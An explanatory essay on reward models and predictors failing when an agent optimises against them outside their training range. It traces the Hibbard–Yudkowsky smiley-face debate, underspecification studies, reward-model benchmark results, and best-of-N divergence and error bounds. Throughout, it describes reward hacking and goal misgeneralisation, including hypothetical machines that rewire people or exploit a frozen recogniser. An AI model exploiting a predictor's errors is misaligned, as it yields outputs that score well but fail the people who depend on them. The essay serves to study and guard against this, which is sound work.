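# Maximising a learned predictor outside its training distribution

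## The question and where it came from

Engineers often cannot write down what they want a machine-learning system to achieve. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a happy person, for example, though most people can recognise either. A common workaround is to collect examples with human labels or laboratory measurements, train a model on them to estimate how much of the wanted quality a new input has, and then use a second system to produce whatever the first model rates highest. AI safety researchers have argued since the early 2000s about a weakness in this approach. The first model was trained to be accurate on one range of inputs, and the search for high ratings can lead the second system outside that range.

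The first model is a predictor, and the quality it estimates is the target feature. The predictor's training domain is the range of inputs its training examples came from. Every input has a predicted score, which is the predictor's output, and a true score, which is how much of the target feature the input has. The second system is the agent, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy more exactly as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. They call the predictor a reward model when it learns from a user's feedback and its output serves as the agent's reward. In their design, the user keeps giving feedback and the reward model keeps learning while the agent trains. By contrast, the builders of a frozen predictor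 stop training it before the agent starts optimising against it.

### Two ways for the inputs to change

Suppose a supermarket chain pays its tomato growers by ripeness, which it measures with a camera. The camera's software was trained on photographs of vine-ripened tomatoes paired with sugar readings, and among those tomatoes redness tracks sugar very well. One year a cold spring leaves the whole crop paler than usual, and the software gets the ripeness of some tomatoes wrong. This is a natural shift, because the weather that caused it does not depend on the software's output.

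Now suppose the growers discover that ethylene gas turns green tomatoes red, and that the camera gives these tomatoes full marks. The share of gassed fruit climbs month after month because it scores well. This is an agent-caused shift. The cold spring also produced fruit unfamiliar to the predictor, but that change didn't depend on the predictor's mistakes. The growers found one of those mistakes and kept producing fruit that triggered it. They need not intend to deceive anyone; they only need to repeat what scored well. The chain could have tested the camera on a thousand photographs held back from training and found it almost perfect, because those photographs also showed vine-ripened fruit.

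### Measuring how far the agent has moved

The simplest agent of this kind needs no training. It uses a model that already produces outputs of the right sort, such as a chatbot, whose existing behaviour is called the reference policy. The agent draws N outputs from this policy, scores each with the predictor, and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. This method is called best-of-N, and a larger N optimises the predicted score more strongly.

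To compare best-of-N with other methods, researchers need to measure how far a policy has moved from the one it started as, called the reference policy. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the outputs that the new policy produces. It is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

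For best-of-N there is a short formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived by ranking outputs. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, u has density N·u^(N−1), so the logarithm of the ratio is log N + (N − 1)·log u. The average of log u under this density is −1/N, so the average of the whole expression is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is exact when no two outputs tie and an upper bound when some do. For N = 16 it gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For N = 1,000 it gives about 5.91 nats, and going from a thousand samples to a million adds only about 6.9 more.

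Best-of-N can also make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so it never reaches anything that policy would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy step by step towards higher reward, has no such cap unless its designers add one. The KL divergence does not measure whether moving away from the reference policy improved the outputs. To find out, experimenters have to plot both the true score and the predicted score against the KL divergence. In some experiments the predicted score keeps rising after the true score has begun to fall, which is called overoptimisation.

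### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison described an early version of the two-stage design in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He wanted machines to have learned values rather than rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people. Laws are ambiguous and need judgement to apply, and he did not want a super-intelligent machine searching them for loopholes as a lawyer would. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced a behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines could also learn to forecast future happiness and use the forecasts as values.

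He did warn that a machine that maximised average human happiness might have its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died, but that worry is about choosing the wrong quantity to maximise. In the column, he does not consider whether the recogniser would still recognise happiness correctly once a far more capable machine was acting on its output. He describes the recogniser as "hard-wired", which makes it a frozen predictor, and "relatively simple", which makes it much less sophisticated than the agent it is supposed to guide.

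### The smiley-face objection

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used the column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If so, a superintelligence that used the network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

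Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that the scenario rests on contradictory assumptions, because its machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that even simple networks can learn that distinction. In his first response to the draft, he argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, people will also be able to build recognisers more accurate than any human.

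In the email thread *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine is its code, so it does not inspect the code as a set of instructions and hand it back if it looks wrong. He also explained why ordinary training would not catch the error. At first the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody shows it one labelled "not a smile". Once it can make them, it is too late to correct it, because the enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns.

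Six days later, in the same thread, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from deciding which of them belongs to a class. The rest of the argument depends on this distinction. Telling two different photographs apart is easy, because they are different strings of ones and zeros and a test for equality is enough. Deciding which of them belongs to the class "smile" depends on what the person who labelled the examples had in mind, and the photographs don't contain that information. So a superintelligence could tell molecular smileys from human smiles and still count both as positive cases. He held that more computing power would not help, and that a neural network the size of a planet could make the same mistake if given the same examples.

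In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) calculated how many ways there are to divide a set of images into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them. A training set containing a few smiles, frowns, cats and boats is compatible both with a division that counts molecular smileys as smiles and with one that doesn't. Which division the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in the learning method makes it prefer one generalisation to another when the examples allow both.

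The counting argument shows that the examples do not determine the right answer, but it does not show how often real learning methods reach that answer anyway. People also learn what "smile" means from a limited number of examples, and they mostly agree with one another afterwards.

### The best case for each side

Hibbard replied on 15 June 2006, conceding that "classify as humans do" was a better phrase than "recognise accurately" but arguing that it supported his own position. Humans constantly depend on shared classifications, he argued, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent mind will learn that consensus if agreement with humans reinforces its classifications. By then he had also dropped the hard-wired recogniser. In his 2004 design, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by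 those people's agreement, while another set learns behaviour.

Shane Legg, who later worked on reward modelling at DeepMind and is one of Leike's co-authors, made a more theoretical argument for the same side in a comment under *Magical Categories*. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions about the world. He concluded that a superintelligent machine would fill the world with smiley faces only if they were its actual goal, not by accident.

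Legg's argument concerns what the agent understands, while Yudkowsky's objection concerns what the reward responds to. In the 2001 design, a simple recogniser, frozen early, determines the reward, and a separate, vastly more capable agent receives it. The agent may understand exactly how a molecular smiley differs from a happy person, but nothing in the design passes that understanding to the recogniser. The charge of contradiction therefore fails for the proposal as Hibbard first published it, because the agent can be clever while the recogniser stays stupid.

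The charge is stronger for the 2004 design, where the recogniser keeps learning and it is no longer obvious why it should stay crude while everything around it improves. Yudkowsky replied by applying the same objection to human agreement. If agreement defines happiness, the machine needs a classifier for agreement, and tiny molecular speakers that chirp approval might satisfy that classifier. This reply has some force, but it also assumes that the agent reaches such cases before people have had the chance to label them. Hibbard is right that even a simple network can learn to reject smileys if someone includes them among the negative examples, but someone has to think of them first or notice them in time. Neither man had experimental evidence on how often that would happen.

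Richard Loosemore later took Hibbard's side and, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, proposed checking code that would make the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans seemed to depart from what they intended. Loosemore reports that Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that a machine obliged to ask before acting would also have to ask before the rewiring. His reply works if the check is a condition on every action, but if the check is another score to maximise, it is a second predictor open to the same doubts as the first. Even as a condition, the check requires the machine to recognise which plans it must ask about and what counts as approval.

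The same debate also raised a failure that involves no predictor error. Even if the recogniser identified human smiles perfectly in every situation, Yudkowsky's superintelligence would wire human faces into permanent smiles and start making copies, because the designers chose the wrong target feature. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually accepted a related problem, that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and declared the smiley-face argument moot. The argument may be moot for his proposal, but many other systems have a reasonable target, and for those it is still worth asking whether the predictor stays accurate when an agent maximises its output.

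### Three separate questions

The smiley-face story runs several claims together, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the rest.

1. Does the predictor stay accurate on what the agent produces? Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They acknowledge that current methods perform poorly outside the training distribution, and regard this as relevant to the assumption without contradicting it.

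2. Does a more capable agent make matters better or worse? Yudkowsky's machine behaves well while it is weak and fails when it becomes strong. Leike and colleagues allow for both directions: higher performance makes surprising unintended behaviour more likely, but a more competent agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe states.

3. Does the agent pursue the predictor's output at all? Best-of-N does so by construction, since it keeps whatever scores highest. With a trained agent it is an empirical matter. Training rewarded certain behaviour in certain settings, and in a new setting the agent may competently pursue something else, which is goal misgeneralisation. Such an agent might never make a molecular smiley, however highly the predictor would have scored one, and its behaviour could still be nothing like what the designers wanted.

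## What a predictor learns from a restricted domain

A predictor's held-out accuracy is the share of labelled examples kept back from training that it gets right. Those examples come from the training domain, so high accuracy on them is much weaker evidence of accuracy on other kinds of input. How much weaker depends on how far the functions that fit the examples disagree outside that domain, and on which of those functions training tends to produce.

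### Two rules that fit the same answers

Suppose people compare pairs of chatbot answers. No answer in the data runs past 300 words, and within that range people tend to prefer the longer one. Engineers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual statistical model for this, which gives every answer a score r and sets

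P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until the choices people made come out as probable as possible.

Suppose one reward model gives one point per hundred words, without limit, and a second does the same up to 300 words but gives three points to anything longer. For a 300-word answer against a 200-word one, both models give a difference of one point, and so a 73% chance that a person picks the longer answer. They agree on every pair in the data, so no held-out test can separate them, and ten times as many answers of under 300 words wouldn't help. At 3,000 words, the first model gives 30 points and the second gives three. Against a 300-word answer, the first model therefore predicts that a person will almost certainly pick the 3,000-word answer, while the second predicts a 50% chance. Both models are wrong if people find 3,000 words tedious.

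The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the result. A predicted score of 30 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers, and here nobody compared an answer of that length with any other.

Length in this example is a shortcut feature, meaning that it correlates with the target feature in the training domain but may not elsewhere. Polished style is another. Shortcuts can also be cruder than these. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes reward models for answers about images that learned to rely on the text alone. This shortcut gave high accuracy on test data similar to the training data but generalised poorly to other data.

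### Equal test scores, different predictors

Yudkowsky's counting argument does not establish whether ordinary training ever returns more than one of the functions that fit the same examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a large team mostly at Google, tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They trained the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and then ran all the copies on inputs from outside the training domain.

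The simplest case in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the usual formula for the peak gives about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot two such fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point.

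Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, were trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. All fifty copies also lost most of their accuracy, averaging only 19.7%. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but it doesn't explain the 56-point drop they share, which is much larger than the differences between them.

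The same thing happened in more practical settings. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A hundred copies of a language model called BERT rated the similarity of sentences, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues then measured how strongly each copy associated professions with women or men. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, so the seed strongly affected how much a copy relied on the shortcut.

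A predictor may also learn a shortcut because it improves accuracy in the training domain. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought malignant. The ink carried information from the doctors' examination that the picture of the lesion might lack, so the most accurate predictor in that domain had to use it. Retraining with a new seed would not remove this kind of shortcut, and choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy would select for it.

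### When accuracy carries over

For many natural shifts, held-out accuracy is still informative about accuracy outside the training domain. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data. With both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on a freshly collected set of photographs, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the amount of training data, training time or model size moved models along the line but rarely off it.

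Accuracy on the unfamiliar data was generally lower, sometimes by a lot, but the models' ranking carried over and the drop could be estimated well. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that where this pattern holds, the rate at which two neural networks agree with each other also follows a line. An engineer can then estimate accuracy on new data without labelling any of it.

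The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differed widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with practically the same accuracy. The kind of shift also matters. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of ordinary objects in varied settings, the fifty ResNets' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The large spreads came from artificial corruptions, and some of those, including Gaussian noise, are also exceptions to the linear trend that Miller and colleagues found.

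Their most striking exception is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue images in which the unfamiliar data come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% at the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at this collection more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*. As they retrained the last layer of a network for more rounds, accuracy on the familiar hospitals rose slightly while accuracy at the new one often fell. The trend became obvious when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another. It disappeared when they kept only models trained for a fixed number of rounds and put them all on one plot, which may be why earlier studies had missed it.

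They also give a small linear model of the cause. Some features have the same relation to the target everywhere, while others track it closely in the training domain and loosely outside. Adding a feature of the second kind always lowers error in the training domain but can raise it outside. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together be enough to make the correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training domain negative.

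An average over the unfamiliar data can also conceal such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for groups of images on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was +0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was +0.89 overall but −0.77 on up to 1,000 of about 6,100 images.

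A search for bad cases will tend to find some, so these figures call for caution. But Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models that were not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the hardest images showed the same reversal. The clearly reversed group made up only about 6% of the images in a set of sketches, but about three-quarters of the X-ray data, which makes the X-ray result hard to dismiss.

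*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers an explanation for the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Popular test sets rarely include shifts that make a model's shortcut misleading. For example, photographs of cows in other fields won't reveal that a model relies on grass to recognise cows. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for forecasting accuracy on new data, found that these methods fail when the data contain subgroups defined by a strong shortcut.

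### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Reward models are especially prone to this problem because length, confidence and polish so often accompany good answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test made of 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one deliberately flawed. For the legal and policy questions, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then rewrote each one to introduce a single fault, such as an unsupported appeal to authority or a missing step in the reasoning. The flawed versions were on average only 1% longer, so a simple preference for length can't explain the errors on these pairs. The other 419 pairs, on general topics, came from an older benchmark.

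The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model rates the sound answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Liu, Bo and colleagues also used the hard set of another benchmark, RM-Bench, in which the correct answer is presented more plainly than the wrong one.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | RewardHackBench average | Its worst subcategory | RM-Bench hard average | RM-Bench hard, chat only |
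|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 | 68% | 34% | 57% | 26% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 | 70% | 46% | 60% | 24% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 74% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 83% | 66% | 69% | 55% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71% | 43% | 44% | 17% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 84% | 61% | 55% | 33% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 | 72% | 40% | 50% | 21% |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 80% | 61% | 63% | 29% |

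Here too, the averages hide large differences between subcategories. The 21% is for pairs in which GPT-5-mini had removed the appropriate caveats from one answer, and GRM-Llama scored that overconfident version higher nearly four times out of five. Yet the same model got every pair right in one of the two subcategories of broken reasoning. On chat questions in the hard set, seven of the eight models did much worse than guessing. Random errors would leave them near 50%, so scores of 17% or 33% mean that style pushed the predictions towards the wrong answer.

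The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. Skywork-Llama-3.1 comes first on RewardHackBench and fifth on the hard set. We can't tell from either ranking which model would give the best results once an agent optimised against it; that would need separate experiments. All eight models are openly available and none has more than 20 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about large companies' proprietary reward models.

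### What size and variety have improved

Larger models trained on more data perform better on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image tests with BiT, a scaled-up network first trained on 300 million images. Held-out accuracy rose by 10 points over ResNet-50, to 86.2%. Accuracy on pixelated images rose by 36 points, to 55.5%, and accuracy on ObjectNet doubled to 52%. BiT had both more parameters and more data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Copies of BiT still differed from one another, and on images with altered contrast the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points, about twenty times what it was on ordinary photographs.

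Size alone has had a less consistent effect on reward models. Within the InternLM2 family, increasing the parameter count from 1.8 to 20 billion raised average accuracy on RewardHackBench from 70% to 80%, but lowered accuracy from 96% to 79% in one subcategory of answers that imitate authority. The 20-billion-parameter model also has a lower average than the best models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, although it beats each of them in six of the thirteen subcategories. Differences in training data between the families could easily explain this.

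Training a reward model on examples of a known flaw helps correct that flaw. Liu, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on a mixture of general comparisons and pairs from their own training set. With five general comparisons for every added pair, average accuracy on the subcategories they were trying to repair rose from 62% to 70%. Accuracy on the hard set of RM-Bench rose only from 56% to 57%, so little of the improvement transferred. This is a weak test of whether more varied examples would help, because the training set held only about 160 pairs, all from professional fields.

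*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for models that answer questions about images. As the training set covered more kinds of misleading shortcut, two such models improved on kinds they had never seen. They also got worse on ordinary images, so a builder who compared versions by ordinary accuracy alone might reject the more robust one. More examples from the same narrow range don't have this benefit, because only a case on which the competing rules disagree can separate them. Someone has to supply that case, or get the system to propose rival rules and find out which one people meant, as in the work on concept extrapolation.

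### Inputs that nobody optimised

Nobody chose these test inputs to raise a predicted score. Hospitals don't choose tissue stains to raise a classifier's score, and GPT-5-mini was told to write flawed legal answers, with no best-of-N search against a reward model.

A calculation by D'Amour and colleagues comes closest to such a search. They considered two copies of a simple neural network with a random first layer. The copies had different random weights but the same held-out error. A small shift in the inputs, aimed at one copy, roughly tripled that copy's error and hardly changed the other's. They designed the shift to cause errors in either direction, whereas an agent that seeks high scores benefits only from errors that make an output look better than it is.

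## How far average accuracy carries over when the agent chooses the inputs

An agent that optimises against a predictor changes how often each output occurs, so the predictor's average error can differ greatly from its error on a held-out test. If the agent only changes the frequencies of outputs the reference policy already produces, an inequality limits how much the average error can increase.

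### A limit on the agent's average error

The reference policy produces an output y with probability p(y), and the optimised policy produces it with probability q(y). Let w(y) = q(y)/p(y), and let d(y) be the predictor's error on y, measured as the absolute difference between the predicted and true scores. Engineers can estimate the mean squared error under the reference policy, e², by sampling from that policy and measuring true scores, but they want to know the average of d under the optimised policy.

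Since q = p·w, averaging d over the optimised policy's outputs gives the same number as averaging w·d over the reference policy's outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product. It is never more than the square root of the average square of one factor times the average square of the other, so

average of d under q ≤ √(average of w² under p × e²)

The average of w² under p is the sum of p·w·w over all outputs. Because p·w = q, this equals the average of w under q. That average is the coverage coefficient, C, which is how many times likelier the optimised policy's outputs are, on average, than they were under the reference policy. The bound is therefore

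average error under the optimised policy ≤ √(C·e²)

C equals 1 when the two policies are identical and is larger otherwise. It is at least exp(KL), because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 10 nats, C is at least 22,000, which multiplies e by at least 148.

For best-of-N, C follows from the same ranking argument as the KL formula. The ratio for an output at rank u is N·u^(N−1), and its average over the outputs that best-of-N chooses is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2 when N is large. Mroueh (2024) derives the equivalent result for the chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Like the KL formula, the formula for C is exact if there are no ties and otherwise an upper bound.

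### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a predictor gives exactly the right score to 99% of the reference policy's outputs, whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The other 1% have a true score of 0, but the predictor gives them 1, higher than any other output. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, so its square root, e, is 0.1.

Best-of-N picks a bad output whenever at least one of its N draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The error is one point for a bad pick and zero for a good one, so the average error is also 1 − 0.99^N.

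| N | Chance of a bad pick (the average error) | Bound, √(C·e²) | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The true score peaks at around ten draws. Further draws add little to the quality of the best good output but keep increasing the chance of a bad one. The predicted score rises with N throughout, so anyone who looked only at that column would choose the largest N available. The predictor doesn't change with N, and it would still be 99% accurate on a fresh sample of the reference policy's outputs.

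At N = 256 the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error in this example. This is partly because the formula for C ignores ties. The bad outputs all tie for the top score, and accounting for this lowers C from 128 to about 86 and the bound to 0.93, compared with a true value of 0.92. The Cauchy–Schwarz step therefore loosens the bound very little here, although at N = 1 it gave a bound ten times too high.

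Engineers also have to estimate e² from a finite test, which can easily miss rare errors. If a predictor makes no mistakes on 1,000 test outputs, its error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, because a predictor with that rate would pass the same test about 5% of the time. At that rate, if every mistake were a bad output given the top score, best-of-256 would pick one 54% of the time. The tomato buyers' thousand held-back photographs would give no more assurance than this, even if they had shown the right kind of fruit. The bound depends on the error on the reference policy's outputs, which engineers can estimate with data from the training domain only if those data resemble the outputs.

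### What holds for every method

The bound compares predicted scores with true ones, so it doesn't measure how close the agent's outputs come to the best available. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study that gap in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. For a fixed prompt, they pick a comparator, which is any policy with a high true score that an engineer might want to match. The agent's shortfall is the comparator's average true score minus the agent's.

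The comparator has its own coverage coefficient, C*, which measures how rare its outputs are under the reference policy. A comparator that produces only the best 1% of the reference policy's outputs has a C* of 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any achievable C* of 16 or more, there are cases in which

shortfall ≥ ¼·√(C*·e²)

With e² = 0.01 and C* = 100, that is a quarter of a point. More computing power doesn't help, because the limit comes from information the predictor's scores don't provide.

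The proof uses a predictor that gives every output the same score. If the method moves far from the reference policy, the true scores may be low where it moved, and not moving would have been better. If it stays close, the true scores may be high somewhere it did not go. The predictor has the same mean squared error in both cases, so e² can't be used to choose between moving far and staying close. However, the proof lets the true scores take any size, and a bounded scale would rule out some of these cases.

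Huang and colleagues then analyse best-of-N itself. Let R be the highest possible score. Once N is large enough, and ignoring constant factors, they show that

shortfall ≤ R·C*·log(R/e)/N + √(N·e²)

The term that shrinks as N grows reflects the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the comparator's outputs. The term that grows, √(N·e²), comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, with C replaced by N because best-of-N never makes an output more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw.

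Since N is the only setting, an engineer can't reduce one risk without increasing the other. With R = 1, C* = 10 and e = 0.01, and ignoring the constants and the logarithm, the sum is smallest at about 159 draws, where it is 0.19. Reducing the error to a tenth moves the best N to about 737 and the sum to 0.04, which makes the guarantee less than five times better. In general, the smallest sum falls in proportion to e^(2/3), whereas the lower limit for all methods falls in proportion to e.

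Huang and colleagues show that this gap is real and not just a weakness of the proof. They construct cases in which the shortfall grows as √(N·e²), and others in which no choice of N brings it below e^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They also give a more cautious selection rule that closes the gap.

Best-of-N does better when the comparator can make any single output only a limited number of times likelier than the reference policy does. The risk of missing good outputs then falls exponentially with N, and a well-chosen N gives a shortfall proportional to e, up to a logarithmic factor. Tasks with right and wrong answers can satisfy this condition. For example, suppose the reference policy is right a tenth of the time, and the comparator gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Each correct answer is then ten times as likely under the comparator, so the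 average ratio and the largest ratio are both ten.

### Counting wins instead of points

Adam Block, a co-author of the paper, has since argued that these results make best-of-N look worse than it is. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, he and Sriraman (2026) object to squared error because doubling every predicted score changes the error but not which response best-of-N picks. They also point out that reward models usually learn from comparisons, so there may be no numerical true score to subtract from the prediction.

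Their replacement is the pairwise error, ε, which is how often the predictor and the true score disagree about which of two outputs drawn from the reference policy is better. A tie under only one of the two scores counts as half a disagreement. To match, they measure performance by the win rate instead of the average true score. The win rate is how often the policy's output beats one drawn from the reference policy, with ties again counting as half.

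With these definitions, best-of-N's shortfall in win rate is at most about

N·ε·log(1/ε) + the part of the comparator that N draws cannot imitate

The N·ε term arises as before. If the predictor gets a share ε of ordinary pairs wrong, it gets at most a share N·ε wrong when best-of-N supplies one output of each pair. The other term is the comparator's excess probability, which is the part above M times the reference policy's probability, where M = N/log(1/ε). Sriraman and Block also prove a matching lower bound for every method that works from samples and predicted scores. By this measure, no such method can beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

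A badly chosen N is still harmful. In the worked example, the predictor gets a pair wrong when exactly one output is bad, so ε is about 0.02. Best-of-N's win rate rises from 50% with one draw to 82% with ten, then falls to 8% with 256. Sriraman and Block accept this and propose choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the draws, so that increasing N no longer strengthens selection.

The two papers are compatible because they answer different questions. Sriraman and Block show this by proving that a small pairwise error puts no limit on the loss in average true score. In their construction, the predictor gives the same top score to a group of outputs, a few of them worthless and the rest valuable. They can then raise the true scores of the valuable outputs as far as they like without changing the order of any pair, so the loss grows without limit while the pairwise error stays tiny.

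Which measure is better depends on how bad a mistake can be. For chat answers that people judge by preference, the win rate is a sensible measure and the case for best-of-N is fairly strong. But the win rate counts a medical answer that would kill the patient as one loss, the same as an answer that is slightly too wordy. Where rare outputs can be far worse than the rest, the average true score is the better measure, and the earlier, less favourable results apply. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

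### Agents that take many steps

So far the agent has produced only one output. Suppose it now takes H steps, its surroundings change after each one, and the predictor scores the whole sequence. The surroundings respond to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their probabilities cancel from the ratio w, leaving the product of the ratios at each step. If each step contributes a coefficient c regardless of the earlier steps, then C = c^H.

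With c = 1.1, the policy has changed only slightly at any one step, yet C passes 100 at the 49th step and is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. Once C passes 100, a predictor with e = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 has no guarantee left.

A chatbot's answer is a case of this kind, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning can shift the probability of every token. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it selects among whole answers, which keeps C below N however long the answers are.

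If the predictor scores each step separately, the error bound can be tighter, because its coefficient compares only how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. *CLARE* (2023), a method for learning rewards from recorded behaviour, applies the chi-squared divergence to these visit frequencies. The total error over H steps is at most H·√(C·e²), where C is the coefficient for visits and e² is now the mean squared error per step over the reference policy's visits. This C is never larger than the one for whole sequences, and it can be much smaller if the optimised policy keeps returning to familiar situations.

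A predictor's high average accuracy under a reference policy may not carry over to an optimised policy. For example, suppose a building's corridor has ten forks, and the reference policy turns right half the time at each fork while the optimised policy always turns right. The optimised policy ends every run in a room that the reference policy reaches, on average, once in 1,024 runs. A predictor that is wrong only in that room is right on nearly all of the reference policy's runs but wrong at the end of every run by the optimised policy.

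If the agent reaches a situation that the reference policy never visits, w involves a division by zero, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. Yudkowsky's molecular smileys are such a case. The recogniser's accuracy before the machine can make them, however high, does not limit its error afterwards.

### Why the worst case need not happen

A large bound means that serious error is possible, not that it is likely. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is an equality only if the optimised policy favours each output in proportion to the predictor's error on it. The worked example came close to equality at N = 256 because I put the predictor's mistakes where they would increase the error most.

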